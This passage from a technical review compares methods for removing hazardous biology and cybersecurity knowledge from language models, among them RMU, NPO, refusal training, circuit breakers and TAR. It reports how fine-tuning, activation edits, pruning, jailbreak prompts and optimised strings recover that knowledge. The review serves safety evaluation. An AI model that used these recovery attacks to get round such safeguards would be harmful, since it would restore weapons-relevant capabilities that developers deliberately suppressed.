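
L_retain = average over R of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖².

The total loss is L_forget + α · L_retain, where α weights the retain loss on ordinary text. Training changes only the MLPs in layers ℓ − 2, ℓ − 1 and ℓ, since Li and colleagues took MLPs to encode knowledge. To remove knowledge of both biology and cybersecurity, they alternated updates between the two subjects.

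Unlike gradient ascent, RMU has a forget loss with a minimum of zero, which it reaches when every token of hazardous text produces exactly c·u. Li and colleagues set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B. If the original activation were negligible, the forget loss would start at about 6.5², or 42. A squared shift of 0.035 on retain text would add as much to the total loss, because α multiplies it by 1,200. Training therefore strongly favours changes that affect hazardous text and almost nothing else.

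RMU uses a random direction because a more meaningful one turned out to be unnecessary. Its predecessor, CUT, compared the activations for prompts telling the model it was a novice or an expert in a dangerous subject. It then pushed the activations for hazardous text in the novice direction, which was intended to give the model a novice's knowledge. When Li and colleagues investigated why CUT worked, they found that the benefit came from making the activations larger, and that a random vector of the same length worked equally well. This undermines the original account of RMU as turning an expert into a novice.

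### Why the output becomes gibberish

After RMU, the later layers receive roughly the same oversized vector for every token of a hazardous prompt. The vector contains almost no information about the question, and those layers were never trained on inputs like it, so their output has little to do with what the user asked. Yi-34B, a larger open model, responded to a hazardous biology prompt after RMU with a long repetition of "more" and the letter A.

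The retain loss rises unless activations on ordinary prompts stay close to their original values. To keep both losses low, the three edited layers must distinguish hazardous text from other text and add a large disturbance only when the text is hazardous. In effect, they become a detector that triggers noise. Li and colleagues' measurements on Yi-34B fit this description. Activations on the forget text became much larger after about 200 training steps, while those on general biology and computing text stayed near their original size, even though the only retain text used in training was Wikipedia.

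A detector can block knowledge without removing it. RMU computes its loss at layer ℓ, so the loss cannot depend on any later layer. In Zephyr-7B, where ℓ is 7, RMU leaves 29 of the 32 layers unchanged. Those layers retain whatever they stored about viruses, and a hazardous question that the detector misses could elicit it.

Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from a model's activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance after unlearning. This is evidence that unlearning removed the information, but it doesn't establish that the information has left the weights, because RMU disturbs the activations on these questions and so makes the information harder to read from them. Doshi and Stickland restored most of the lost scores by fine-tuning on ordinary web text, and concluded that both RMU and LLMU learn a filter.

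### Circuit breaking, latent adversarial training and TAR

Circuit breaking applies a similar idea to RMU's, but targets harmful answers in general rather than a field of knowledge. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, found that RMU's random target needed extensive tuning, and instead trained the new activation to be at right angles to the original one. The first term of their loss is the cosine similarity between the two activations, with negative values counted as zero. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 at a right angle, so it has no further effect once they are at right angles. A second term keeps activations on harmless text near their original values. Training begins with all the weight on the first term and gradually shifts until the two count equally. For models that already refuse, Zou and colleagues removed the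 harmful requests from the training examples and kept only the harmful answers, because the method aims to interrupt harmful answers that the model has failed to refuse. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this cut the average success rate of a range of jailbreaks from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss of general ability.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) supplements other training methods. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) alternate between searching for a small change to the activations that makes the unwanted output as likely as possible, with the weights fixed, and training the weights to behave well with that change in place. A limit on the size of the change stops the search from overwriting the activations. For unlearning, they search for a change that brings back the hazardous text, then apply RMU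 or another unlearning method with the change in place. Adding LAT to RMU on Zephyr-7B lowered the cybersecurity score from 28.4% to 24.4% and the MMLU score by 1.2 points. It also lowered the biology score of what Sheshadri and colleagues call gradient ascent from 37.4% to 26.9%, but that baseline uses a gentler loss, based on log(1 − p), whose gradient shrinks as p, the probability of the hazardous text, falls. The combination is hard to configure, and they tested it only on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

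TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, aims to keep a safeguard working after someone downloads the model and fine-tunes it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first apply an ordinary safeguard, then repeatedly simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps. After each simulated attack, they measure how well the safeguard survived and adjust the pre-attack weights to make it survive better. A retain term again preserves the model's performance on ordinary text. They first tried training the model to raise the attacker's prediction loss, but the loss rose sharply for only a few steps before the attacker recovered. Rewarding high entropy instead, meaning probability spread evenly over the possible next words, eventually held back the attacker throughout the simulation. In their tests, TAR withstood far more fine-tuning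 attacks than earlier methods, but it reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects by 10.6 points on average. In the biology experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 54.7% on those subjects after TAR, compared with 65.8% after RMU.

### Choosing the layer, strength and retain data

A developer using RMU must choose the layer ℓ, the strength c, the retain weight α, the number of training batches and the retain text. Li and colleagues searched from the third layer to the last and chose early layers (layer 7 for Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, layer 15 for Yi-34B). The other settings don't carry over well between models. They used a c of 6.5 for Zephyr-7B but 300 for the other two, and α ranged from 350 to 1,600. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes Adaptive RMU, which reduces this problem by scaling the target to the length of the original model's activation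 on the same text. The developer then chooses a multiple of that length instead of an absolute size.

If the unlearning update is too weak or the retain weight too high, WMDP scores hardly move. If the update is too strong, MMLU falls and the model starts to produce nonsense on harmless prompts. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) reports that most combinations tried with RMU on Llama-3 8B had one of these two outcomes. It reports testing retain weights from 1 to 10,000 and choosing 1,000. Doshi and Stickland needed about ten runs for each pairing of model, method and dataset, and found that performance varied significantly between saved versions of the same run. An RMU run takes only about 20 minutes on one high-end chip, so searching for good settings is practical. But a researcher who tunes a new method carefully and runs RMU once with settings copied from earlier work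 will make the new method look better than it is.

Damage from poorly chosen retain data is harder to notice because it may be confined to a few subjects. Li and colleagues also used RMU to remove knowledge of professional and international law from Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on those subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, as intended, but accuracy on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Average MMLU accuracy fell by only about four points. Retain text from neighbouring subjects might prevent this, but it can also teach the model the forgotten knowledge again. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the damage to the random vector as well, because it disturbs activations regardless of which features they represent, and proposes a more selective version.

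### The 2024 scores and the methods of 2026

Li and colleagues' 2024 results for RMU, in percent before and after unlearning, were:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU overall | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
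| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

The two larger models started with more hazardous knowledge than Zephyr-7B and ended near the same level, so RMU also worked on larger models. They also lost a lot of their knowledge of virology and computer security, which suggests that the detector responds to whole subjects more than to the dangerous parts of them. The ascent-based LLMU did much worse on Zephyr-7B, leaving its biology score at 59.5%. LLMU also cut the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 7.33 to 1.00, while RMU kept it at 7.10.

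It is harder to say which method leads in 2026. New work on hazardous knowledge still builds on RMU and its variants and tries to beat them. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (May 2026) uses RMU and Adaptive RMU as its main baselines. Shankar and colleagues mention a method called GRAIL, with reported knowledge retention up to 17% stronger than earlier work, but that result is on privacy and copyright tasks, so it doesn't settle which method leads on hazardous knowledge.

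Even papers that use the same benchmark can be hard to compare. *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) still tests on Zephyr-7B with WMDP and MMLU, but combines the biology and cybersecurity scores into their root mean square. RMU's 2024 scores on Zephyr-7B would combine to 29.7. A method could improve on that just by pushing either score below chance.

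## Unlearning compared with refusal training

Few studies test whether unlearning works better than refusal training. In the most direct comparison, Łucki and colleagues (2024) ran the same attacks on an RMU model, an NPO model and a refusal-trained model.

### Building a fair refusal baseline

As a baseline, Łucki and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions on the topics that the unlearning methods were supposed to remove, because an ordinary chat model's refusal training covers many kinds of request and perhaps very little virology. They had a small version of GPT-4 write about ten multiple-choice questions on each article in WMDP's forget and retain sets, until they had 10,000 questions from each set. They paired each question with a stock refusal and the correct answer, and trained the model to prefer the refusal for hazardous questions and the correct answer for the others. Hazardous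 questions made up half of the training data, and retain questions and ordinary conversations made up a quarter each.

They trained on these pairs with DPO, the method from which NPO descends. Let r₊ be the refusal's probability divided by its probability under the frozen original model, and let r₋ be the same ratio for the correct answer. The loss is

L_DPO = (1/β) · average of log(1 + (r₋/r₊)^β).

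DPO's loss is NPO's loss with r₋/r₊ in place of r, apart from a constant factor. NPO's loss falls only when the correct answer becomes less likely, whereas DPO's also falls when the refusal becomes more likely. A stock refusal starts out as a very improbable reply to an exam question, so its probability can increase a lot. Making the refusal a thousand times more likely reduces DPO's loss exactly as much as making the answer a thousand times less likely.

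*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) compared methods on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. After DPO, the model still gave correct answers about the authors it was meant to forget a probability score of about 84 out of 100, compared with about 10 after NPO or gradient ascent. But DPO's written answers overlapped least with the correct ones, so a researcher who looked only at the text would have concluded that DPO forgot the most.

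Łucki and colleagues scored models by their most probable answer letter, which is meant to measure what a model knows even if it would refuse to answer. But refusal training can also lower this score. The rejected replies on hazardous topics began with the correct letter, so the training made that letter less probable. This probably explains how a model trained to refuse could fall to near chance on a test that ignores refusals.

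Formatting also mattered. An early version of the refusal model, trained only on questions in chat format, scored 28.7% on WMDP biology in that format and 46.8% without it. Using the chat format for only half of the training samples fixed this. Another team could easily have published the early version as its baseline, which would have made refusal training look much weaker than it is.

### Results on Zephyr-7B

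The first and last rows below give scores before any attack. The other rows give the WMDP biology score after an attempt to recover the knowledge. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Unprotected | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, no attack | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain samples | – | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuning on five forget samples | – | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
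| Logit lens (reading answers from inner layers) | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Orthogonalization (removing a direction from the activations) | – | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Enhanced GCG (an optimised string before the question) | – | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Pruning (deleting a few of the weights) | – | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| MMLU, no attack | 58.1 | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |

Before any attack, the small differences between the protected models' biology scores mean little, since a score near 30% on 1,273 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points. RMU scores highest on MMLU, and NPO's score is closer to that of refusal training than to RMU's.

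RMU also does best on the logit lens, a test that tries to decode answers from a model's intermediate layers, because little can be decoded from its scrambled activations. A model that has learned to refuse may still compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end.

RMU does worst on the other five tests. In one, fine-tuning on ten retain samples restored 92% of the points RMU had removed, compared with 80% for refusal training and 66% for NPO. The order is the same in the remaining four tests. Fine-tuning on 1,000 retain samples restored all the lost points in all three models.

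Greater damage to the model can't fully explain why NPO recovered less than refusal training, because refusal training did more damage as measured by MMLU and still recovered more. Stronger training may be part of the explanation. For biology, Łucki and colleagues trained NPO with ten times the learning rate they used for DPO, and for three passes through the data instead of two. They did not report how well a refusal-trained model would resist attack after equally strong training.

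The fine-tuning data also differed, with articles used for RMU and multiple-choice questions for the other two models. Fine-tuning on questions in the test's format should help a model recover its score, so this difference probably favoured RMU, which makes its poor result more convincing. The comparison between NPO and refusal training is cleaner because those two models had the same training questions and fine-tuning data.

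### Whether unlearning is "no different from safety training"

Łucki and colleagues concluded that existing unlearning methods are not different from safety training, because all three models share the same weaknesses. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly restores the knowledge, and removing a direction from the activations restores much of it without changing any weights. The protection also depends on a small share of the weights, from 0.9% for RMU to 2.4% for refusal training. Putting a single string in front of the questions can also recover many of the answers, raising RMU's score from 29.9% to 53.9%. The string adds no biology knowledge, so the model must already have had it.

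This is a good argument that none of the three methods removed the knowledge, but the methods could still differ in strength. All six attacks recovered less knowledge from the NPO model than from the refusal-trained model, by 3 to 10 points, and the NPO model kept slightly more general ability. Łucki and colleagues themselves see signs of deeper unlearning in NPO. RMU differs from refusal training by 16 points on the logit lens and by more than 7 on MMLU, though a developer would care more about the MMLU difference.

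RMU's designers intended it for models behind an API, where the threat is a jailbreak, but in this test the optimised string recovered more from the RMU model than from the refusal-trained one. Someone who downloads the weights can also undo RMU more easily than refusal training. The main remaining reason to prefer RMU is that it does less damage to the rest of the model.

However, these scores, including RMU's 53.9%, may overstate how much an attacker who needs written help would gain. With the optimised strings, the RMU model often wrote fluent, confident but wrong answers, and the strings that recovered the most multiple-choice accuracy did not always restore readable text.

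Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their categories of suppression, obfuscation and refusal overlap. The results on Zephyr-7B suggest that a method's category is also a poor predictor of how robust it is.

### One model, one refusal method, one benchmark

The ranking changes when Łucki and colleagues repeat the biology tests in chat format. Fine-tuning on five forget samples brings the refusal-trained model to 60.7%, about the same as RMU at 60.3%. The optimised string now works least well on the refusal-trained model (47.8%) and slightly better on NPO (49.4%) and RMU (51.4%). On cybersecurity, where the unprotected model scores only 42.6%, fine-tuning on five forget samples brings all three methods to between 40.0% and 41.7%. NPO seems to resist fine-tuning best on biology, while RMU and refusal training are too close to rank with confidence.

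The effects of refusal training also spread beyond its topic. The model trained to refuse biology questions scored 33.5% on cybersecurity, about the same as a model trained to refuse cybersecurity questions. It scored 28.6% on chemistry, where Zephyr-7B normally scores about 46%. A developer worried about weapons might welcome these low scores, but they also suggest that the model had learned to avoid technical questions in general, which would help explain the loss on MMLU.

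*TamperBench* (2026) suggests that stronger refusal training might not have made the baseline much tougher. After malicious fine-tuning, an undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused about 10% of harmful requests. Four hardened versions, including ones that used circuit breaking and latent adversarial training, refused about 9% to 13%. Only TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks, did clearly better, at 38%.

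*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) benchmarks 65 unlearned models and eight models fine-tuned for robust refusal, with 11 attacks. But it tests the unlearned models for hazardous biology knowledge and the refusal models for resistance to jailbreaks, so its scores don't allow a direct comparison of the two approaches.

### Later studies that include refusal training

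Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closest to a replication in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*. They applied twelve methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three of them based on refusal, and built their refusal data the same way as Łucki and colleagues. They also had the models write answers to WMDP questions, and used a separate model to judge whether each reply implied the correct answer. The original model's replies did so 70% of the time, compared with 24% after refusal training with DPO, 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO.

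NPO's 2% is less impressive than it looks, because the model had partly lost the ability to write and in one example just repeated a meaningless fragment. When Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison on the larger Qwen2.5-14B, NPO and RMU had similar MMLU scores (72% and 76%). On GSM8K, where the model has to write out its solutions, RMU scored 90% and NPO scored zero. This casts doubt on NPO's good results on Zephyr-7B, where MMLU was the only general measure in the comparison and such damage could easily have gone undetected. Refusal training with DPO, by contrast, left Llama's mathematics and instruction-following close to the original level.

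Fan and colleagues averaged each method's rankings for forgetting and general ability. RMU ranked first overall, and DPO ranked first among the refusal methods. When attacked by fine-tuning on the forget set, NPO and similar methods generally held up better than RMU or refusal training. Among the refusal methods, DPO was the most robust when the fine-tuning data was unrelated to biology, but it had no consistent advantage when the data came from the forget set.

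None of this shows whether people can get harmful help from the model by asking for it. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) tested this on four small models that they were also fine-tuning for medical use. They compared DPO on 40,000 preference pairs with gradient ascent on 40,000 harmful examples, using the same medical data for both. On plain harmful questions, gradient ascent reduced the share of harmful replies to zero, and DPO reduced it to at most 2.8%. They then combined the questions with 20 types of jailbreak prompt that the models had not seen in training. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on one of their two jailbreak sets.

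| Model | Medical fine-tuning only | With refusal training (DPO) | With gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48.6 | 6.7 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.3 | 3.5 | 25.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 39.2 | 20.8 | 22.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 45.9 | 28.6 | 42.1 |

Refusal training did better than gradient ascent on all four models, and the second jailbreak set gave the same result. This counts against the original argument that unlearning should resist jailbreaks better. But gradient ascent is the simplest unlearning method, and Sasaki and colleagues also tried more elaborate ones. One of these, SKU, beat DPO on both OLMo models but lost to it on both Llama models. Their own method got close to zero everywhere by making the model forget almost everything outside medicine, so it would be of little use in a general assistant. The study also measures only the models' outputs, so it can't show how much knowledge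 either method left behind.

Unlearned models may resemble refusing ones in the answers they rank highest. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to WMDP's biology questions. The original model picked it 12.4% of the time, compared with 62.5% after unlearning with RMU and 94.2% with NPO. The experiment ranked the options by the probability of their wording, so a method that makes technical text improbable will favour a plain English sentence by default. The result therefore doesn't show that the models had learned to admit ignorance, but it does show that an output score may reveal little about the difference between unlearning and refusal.

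### Training a model to say "I don't know"

DPO needs a rejected answer for every question. A simpler method replaces the answers in the forget set with "I don't know" or a similar phrase and then applies ordinary fine-tuning, usually with some retain data. The loss on the forget set, −log p(refusal | question), has no term for the correct answer, so that answer becomes less likely only because the refusal becomes more likely.

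Refusal training can suppress answers without removing the knowledge behind them. In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to say it didn't know about 30 famous people, then measured how much of each correct answer appeared in its replies. The share was 0.79 before training and 0.46 afterwards, but an instruction to play an obedient assistant brought it back to 0.81. Unlearning the same people by gradient ascent instead lowered the share to 0.27, and the same instruction reduced it further, to 0.16. An attack on the model's activations still raised it to 0.54, so gradient ascent had not removed all the knowledge either.

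This result depends on the amount of training data. With only ten people to forget, "I don't know" training had no visible effect. NPO had none at any dataset size, so the study doesn't show how well successful NPO would resist prompts. Chen and colleagues also used DPO to train the model to prefer made-up answers over correct ones, so their DPO is not a refusal baseline. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check how each one used DPO.

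Fan and colleagues tested a stricter version, IDK+AP, which did better against jailbreaks. It adds a term to preserve normal answers to retain questions. Its replies implied the correct answer only 7% of the time, and jailbreaks barely changed its multiple-choice score. However, it ranked last of the twelve methods on the balance between forgetting and general ability. Fan and colleagues suspected that training the model directly towards fixed refusals was too harsh, and found that a short period of DPO beforehand preserved more general ability.

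When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the refusal also has to fit the reasoning. A model trained to refuse only at the end may still reveal the answer while reasoning. *R-TOFU* (2025) compares three versions of refusal training on the invented authors. Training the model to reason its way to uncertainty scored 0.60 on average, changing only the final answer scored 0.56, and putting a flat refusal in the reasoning scored 0.48.

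### Prompts and filters as a still simpler baseline

A developer who serves a model through an API can also leave its weights alone and control what goes in and out. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, tested two such guardrails on Zephyr-7B. The first was one sentence in front of every question, telling the model to answer incorrectly if the query could help to create a weapon. The second was a filter. A separate small model, Llama-2-7B, judged whether each biology or computing question would suit a general college exam, and if not, the main model received an instruction to give a random wrong answer. (This kind of filter acts on users' questions and has nothing to do with filtering pretraining data.)

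The prompt lowered the WMDP biology score from 63.7% to 48.7%, and the filter lowered it to 47.5%. RMU did much better, lowering it to 31.2%. But the prompt was only one sentence long, and it still did slightly better than SSD, an older unlearning method, which scored 50.2%. The filter did less collateral damage than RMU in the subjects closest to the hazard. With the filter, the virology score fell only from 52.4% to 48.2%, while RMU lowered it to 25.9%. Overall MMLU stayed at 56.6% with the filter, but the prompt cut it to 46.1%.

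The filter probably did poorly on biology because of the model doing the filtering. If Zephyr-7B always answered wrongly when instructed to, a score of 47.5% would mean that the filter caught only about a quarter of the hazardous questions the model could otherwise have answered. A filter built on a current model would presumably catch far more. On TOFU, where almost every question names the author it is about, a search for the names blocked at least 92% of the forget questions and none of the others. Thaker and colleagues took this as a warning about the benchmark, since a test that a keyword search can pass is poor evidence about a model's weights.

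They assumed a user who asks ordinary questions and never tries to get around the guardrail, which is a generous assumption for biological weapons. Łucki and colleagues make a related objection to ECO, a 2024 method that uses a detector to recognise hazardous prompts and then corrupts the model's input. They accept that ECO had the best WMDP results at the time, but don't count it as unlearning, because the underlying model is unchanged and an attacker only has to get past the detector. The objection is fair, although RMU also works much like a detector, but inside the weights. This difference matters little for a model served through an API, where a separate filter is also easier to update, but anyone can run an open-weight model without the filter.

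Some recent methods combine the two approaches. *Distinguishable Deletion* trains the model until it has no confident preference among possible next words on forgotten topics. For each question, the system measures the model's confidence from its raw next-word scores and refuses if confidence is too low. This avoids the gibberish that RMU and gradient ascent produce, and a user who gets past the refusal should recover less of the forgotten knowledge than from a model trained only to refuse. *Distinguishable Deletion* reports average gains over earlier methods of about 25% on Llama models and 33% on Qwen models across TOFU, WMDP and MUSE.

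## Testing whether knowledge was hidden or removed

Suppose an unlearned model scores 30% on WMDP biology, then 60% after fine-tuning on a few thousand virology papers. The score alone can't show whether the fine-tuning recovered knowledge that was still in the weights or taught the model virology afresh. Łucki and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning on as few as five samples, too little text to teach a subject. But a small attack can miss hidden knowledge that a larger one would find. A good test needs enough data to overcome a strong safeguard, and the data must not reveal the answers.

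### Retraining on independent facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed such a test. They start by defining removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, treated as random: in one imaginary world it is 1948 and the training documents reflect this, and in another it is 1949. Let θ be the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the fact if and only if

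I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Zero means that someone who could read every weight would still have to guess the year. A model that knows the year and refuses to give it fails this condition, because its weights still depend on Y.

The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from the rest of the training data. This avoids the earlier problem with Paris, whose status as a capital follows from many other facts.

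Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, apply unlearning to all of them, and split them at random into two sets, T and V. In the attack, called retraining on T (RTT), the attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and tests whether it recovers the facts in V. If unlearning gave the model a general habit of not answering, training on T should break that habit for V as well. Since the facts in T reveal almost nothing about those in V, correct answers on V have to come from knowledge that was still in the weights.

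A high score on V therefore shows that the method only hid the knowledge. A low score is less conclusive, because a better attack might recover more of it. For example, RTT would probably fail against a method that hid each fact in a different part of the model.

Deeb and Roger built four datasets:

| Dataset | Facts | Where the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events in the 20th century | Pretraining |
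| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into categories with little in common | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 biology and cybersecurity questions | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Fine-tuning |

Independent facts are hard to find. Deeb and Roger discarded three quarters of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions so that no two of the remaining questions relied on the same information. In each run, T had 628 facts and V had 157.

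They tested three methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU, and training on random incorrect answers (RIA), which fine-tunes the model on every wrong option as if it were true. They wrote the facts as plain sentences for unlearning and as multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%.

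Gradient difference and RMU lowered accuracy on the forget set considerably, and RIA lowered it less. RTT then restored it almost completely on the three datasets of pretrained facts. Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate above 88% for every method. This rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after RTT divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining.

This ratio slightly overstates how much knowledge the attack recovers because it ignores guessing. Suppose the original model scores 80% after retraining and the unlearned one scores 70%. The raw recovery rate is 70/80, or 88%. Guessing alone scores 25%, so the share of real knowledge recovered is (70 − 25)/(80 − 25), or 82%. The correction is small here, but it is larger when unlearning removes more knowledge. A model that had lost everything would still have a raw recovery rate of 25/80, or 31%.

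The 25% baseline may be too low, because retraining on T can teach even an ignorant model how the questions were written. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP biology. If an ignorant model could learn that strategy from T, the recovered share in the example would be (70 − 46)/(80 − 46), or 71%, which is still most of the knowledge. The only way to find the correct baseline is to retrain an ignorant model on T too.

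The 5% limit on lost accuracy was not why the methods failed to remove the knowledge. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the Years dataset until accuracy on retained material dropped to 25%, RTT still recovered most of the forgotten dates.

They also checked that RTT can recover knowledge they had hidden deliberately. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on invented birthdays, until the model scored 98%. Then they applied unlearning to the second half alone, so the facts had to remain in the first. The retain set was other people's birthdays, so unlearning had to hide some people's birthdays and not others. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and RTT raised it to 83%.

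### A correction about synthetic facts

In the first version of the paper, RTT also recovered the random birthdays. A reviewer for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) then asked about duplicate names, and Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. They replaced the duplicates and reran the experiment. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for gradient difference and RIA.

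A recovery rate below 35% means that accuracy on V was below 35%, however well the original model did. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining. There is therefore little sign that any knowledge remained, and two simple methods appear to have removed these facts from the weights.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks that add the forget set by fine-tuning, such as TOFU and MUSE, may overstate how well an unlearning method removes knowledge learned in pretraining, such as what a model knows about viruses. The evidence for this comes from a single dataset, but a developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge should still give little weight to a good result on TOFU's invented authors alone.

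### Relearning from harmless text

Invented facts can still come back if the unlearning is light. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to make the small model Phi-1.5 forget ten TOFU authors. They then fine-tuned it on other text about those authors, with every mention of one chosen book per author removed. When completing a list of one author's books, the model gave a wrong title, "Tensor Law", before the fine-tuning and the correct one, "Le Petit Sultan", afterwards, although the fine-tuning text did not contain it.

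Hu and colleagues got the same effect, which they call benign relearning, with Harry Potter. After unlearning, a Llama-2-7B model named "Emily" as the character who campaigns for the rights of house-elves, but it named Hermione Granger after fine-tuning on passages that never mention her. Relearning succeeded more than 70% of the time on both datasets when the unlearning was shallow, and less often as the unlearning went further. On TOFU, the success rate also fell after about 40 steps of fine-tuning.

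The TOFU result is good evidence of hidden knowledge, because a model could not deduce an invented title from text that leaves it out. Hu and colleagues' results on WMDP are harder to interpret. They fine-tuned Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B on general background from public articles and had a language model rate the answers to 70 questions. In one example, the rating fell from 8 to 1 after unlearning and returned to 8 after fine-tuning. But background biology may help a model work out an answer, and the rating measured how relevant the answer was, not whether it was correct.

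Doshi and Stickland used text with no particular connection to the subject, a general collection of web pages. Their scores, in percent, were:

| Model and test | Original | After RMU | After fine-tuning on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, WMDP biology | 66.3 | 14.6 | 65.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, WMDP cybersecurity | 42.0 | 10.6 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, WMDP biology | 71.0 | 10.8 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, WMDP cybersecurity | 46.6 | 6.0 | 46.8 |

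They fine-tuned for 1,000 steps, though 100 steps were usually enough on their broader biology dataset. The scores after RMU are below chance because the models often failed to pick any option, so part of the recovery comes from the models answering questions again. But a model needs knowledge to get two thirds of the biology questions right, and it is unlikely to have learned that from a small random sample of the web.

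*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that when unlearned models are trained for equal numbers of steps, text related to the forgotten topic loses most of its advantage over unrelated text in recovering the knowledge. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had found stronger recovery from more relevant text, which supported the usual explanation that related text triggers the model's recall. But BLUR's datasets differed in size, so training once through each gave some of them more steps than others. On the Harry Potter task, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

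Researchers propose that when fine-tuning is used to recover forgotten knowledge, the form of the training sentences matters more than their topic. To test this, they made a model forget ten authors from the TOFU dataset, then tried to recover their full names with two fine-tuning sets. One asked other questions about the same people, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different people, in the same wording as the test, and it consistently recovered more names. When the model had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on questions about the same people recovered nothing, while fine-tuning on questions with the same wording recovered names after a few updates. An answer counted only if it contained the exact name, so a model could not pass by learning just the style of the answers.

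This suggests that the methods had partly learned to block a kind of sentence. Yoon, Hong and colleagues therefore paraphrased the forget set into many forms before unlearning, which made benign relearning less effective and reduced the damage to the model's general ability. Their finding also helps explain why RTT is a strong attack, since the questions in T and V have the same form.

### The case that these tests are inconclusive

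Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that the attacks may put knowledge into the model. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it could not have known anything about TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy on the remaining questions still rose significantly. The questions must contain patterns that help a model guess the answers. In a test on an unlearned model, the same improvement could have been mistaken for recovered knowledge.

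They make a similar argument about the optimised string that Łucki and colleagues put in front of questions. Each four-option answer carries 2 bits of information, so getting 55% of about 1,300 questions right, roughly the RMU model's score with the string, takes about 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, so it could in principle contain the answers.

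But this shows only that the string has room for the answers. Łucki and colleagues optimised it on fewer than ten questions, so it seems unlikely to have picked up the answers to more than a thousand others. To support the argument, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.2-1B until it overfitted to the biology test, optimised a string on that copy using seven questions, and gave the string to the original model. Its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge, but the string may only have helped the original model use knowledge it already had.

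Feng and colleagues' results on answer format are more convincing. With the optimised string, the RMU model scored 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the four letters, and 26.3% when it had to write out an answer. Fine-tuning attacks also restored the unlearned models' scores when they compared letter probabilities, but much less when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, particularly for NPO. A model usually recovered from fewer fine-tuning samples when the samples had the same format as the unlearning data.

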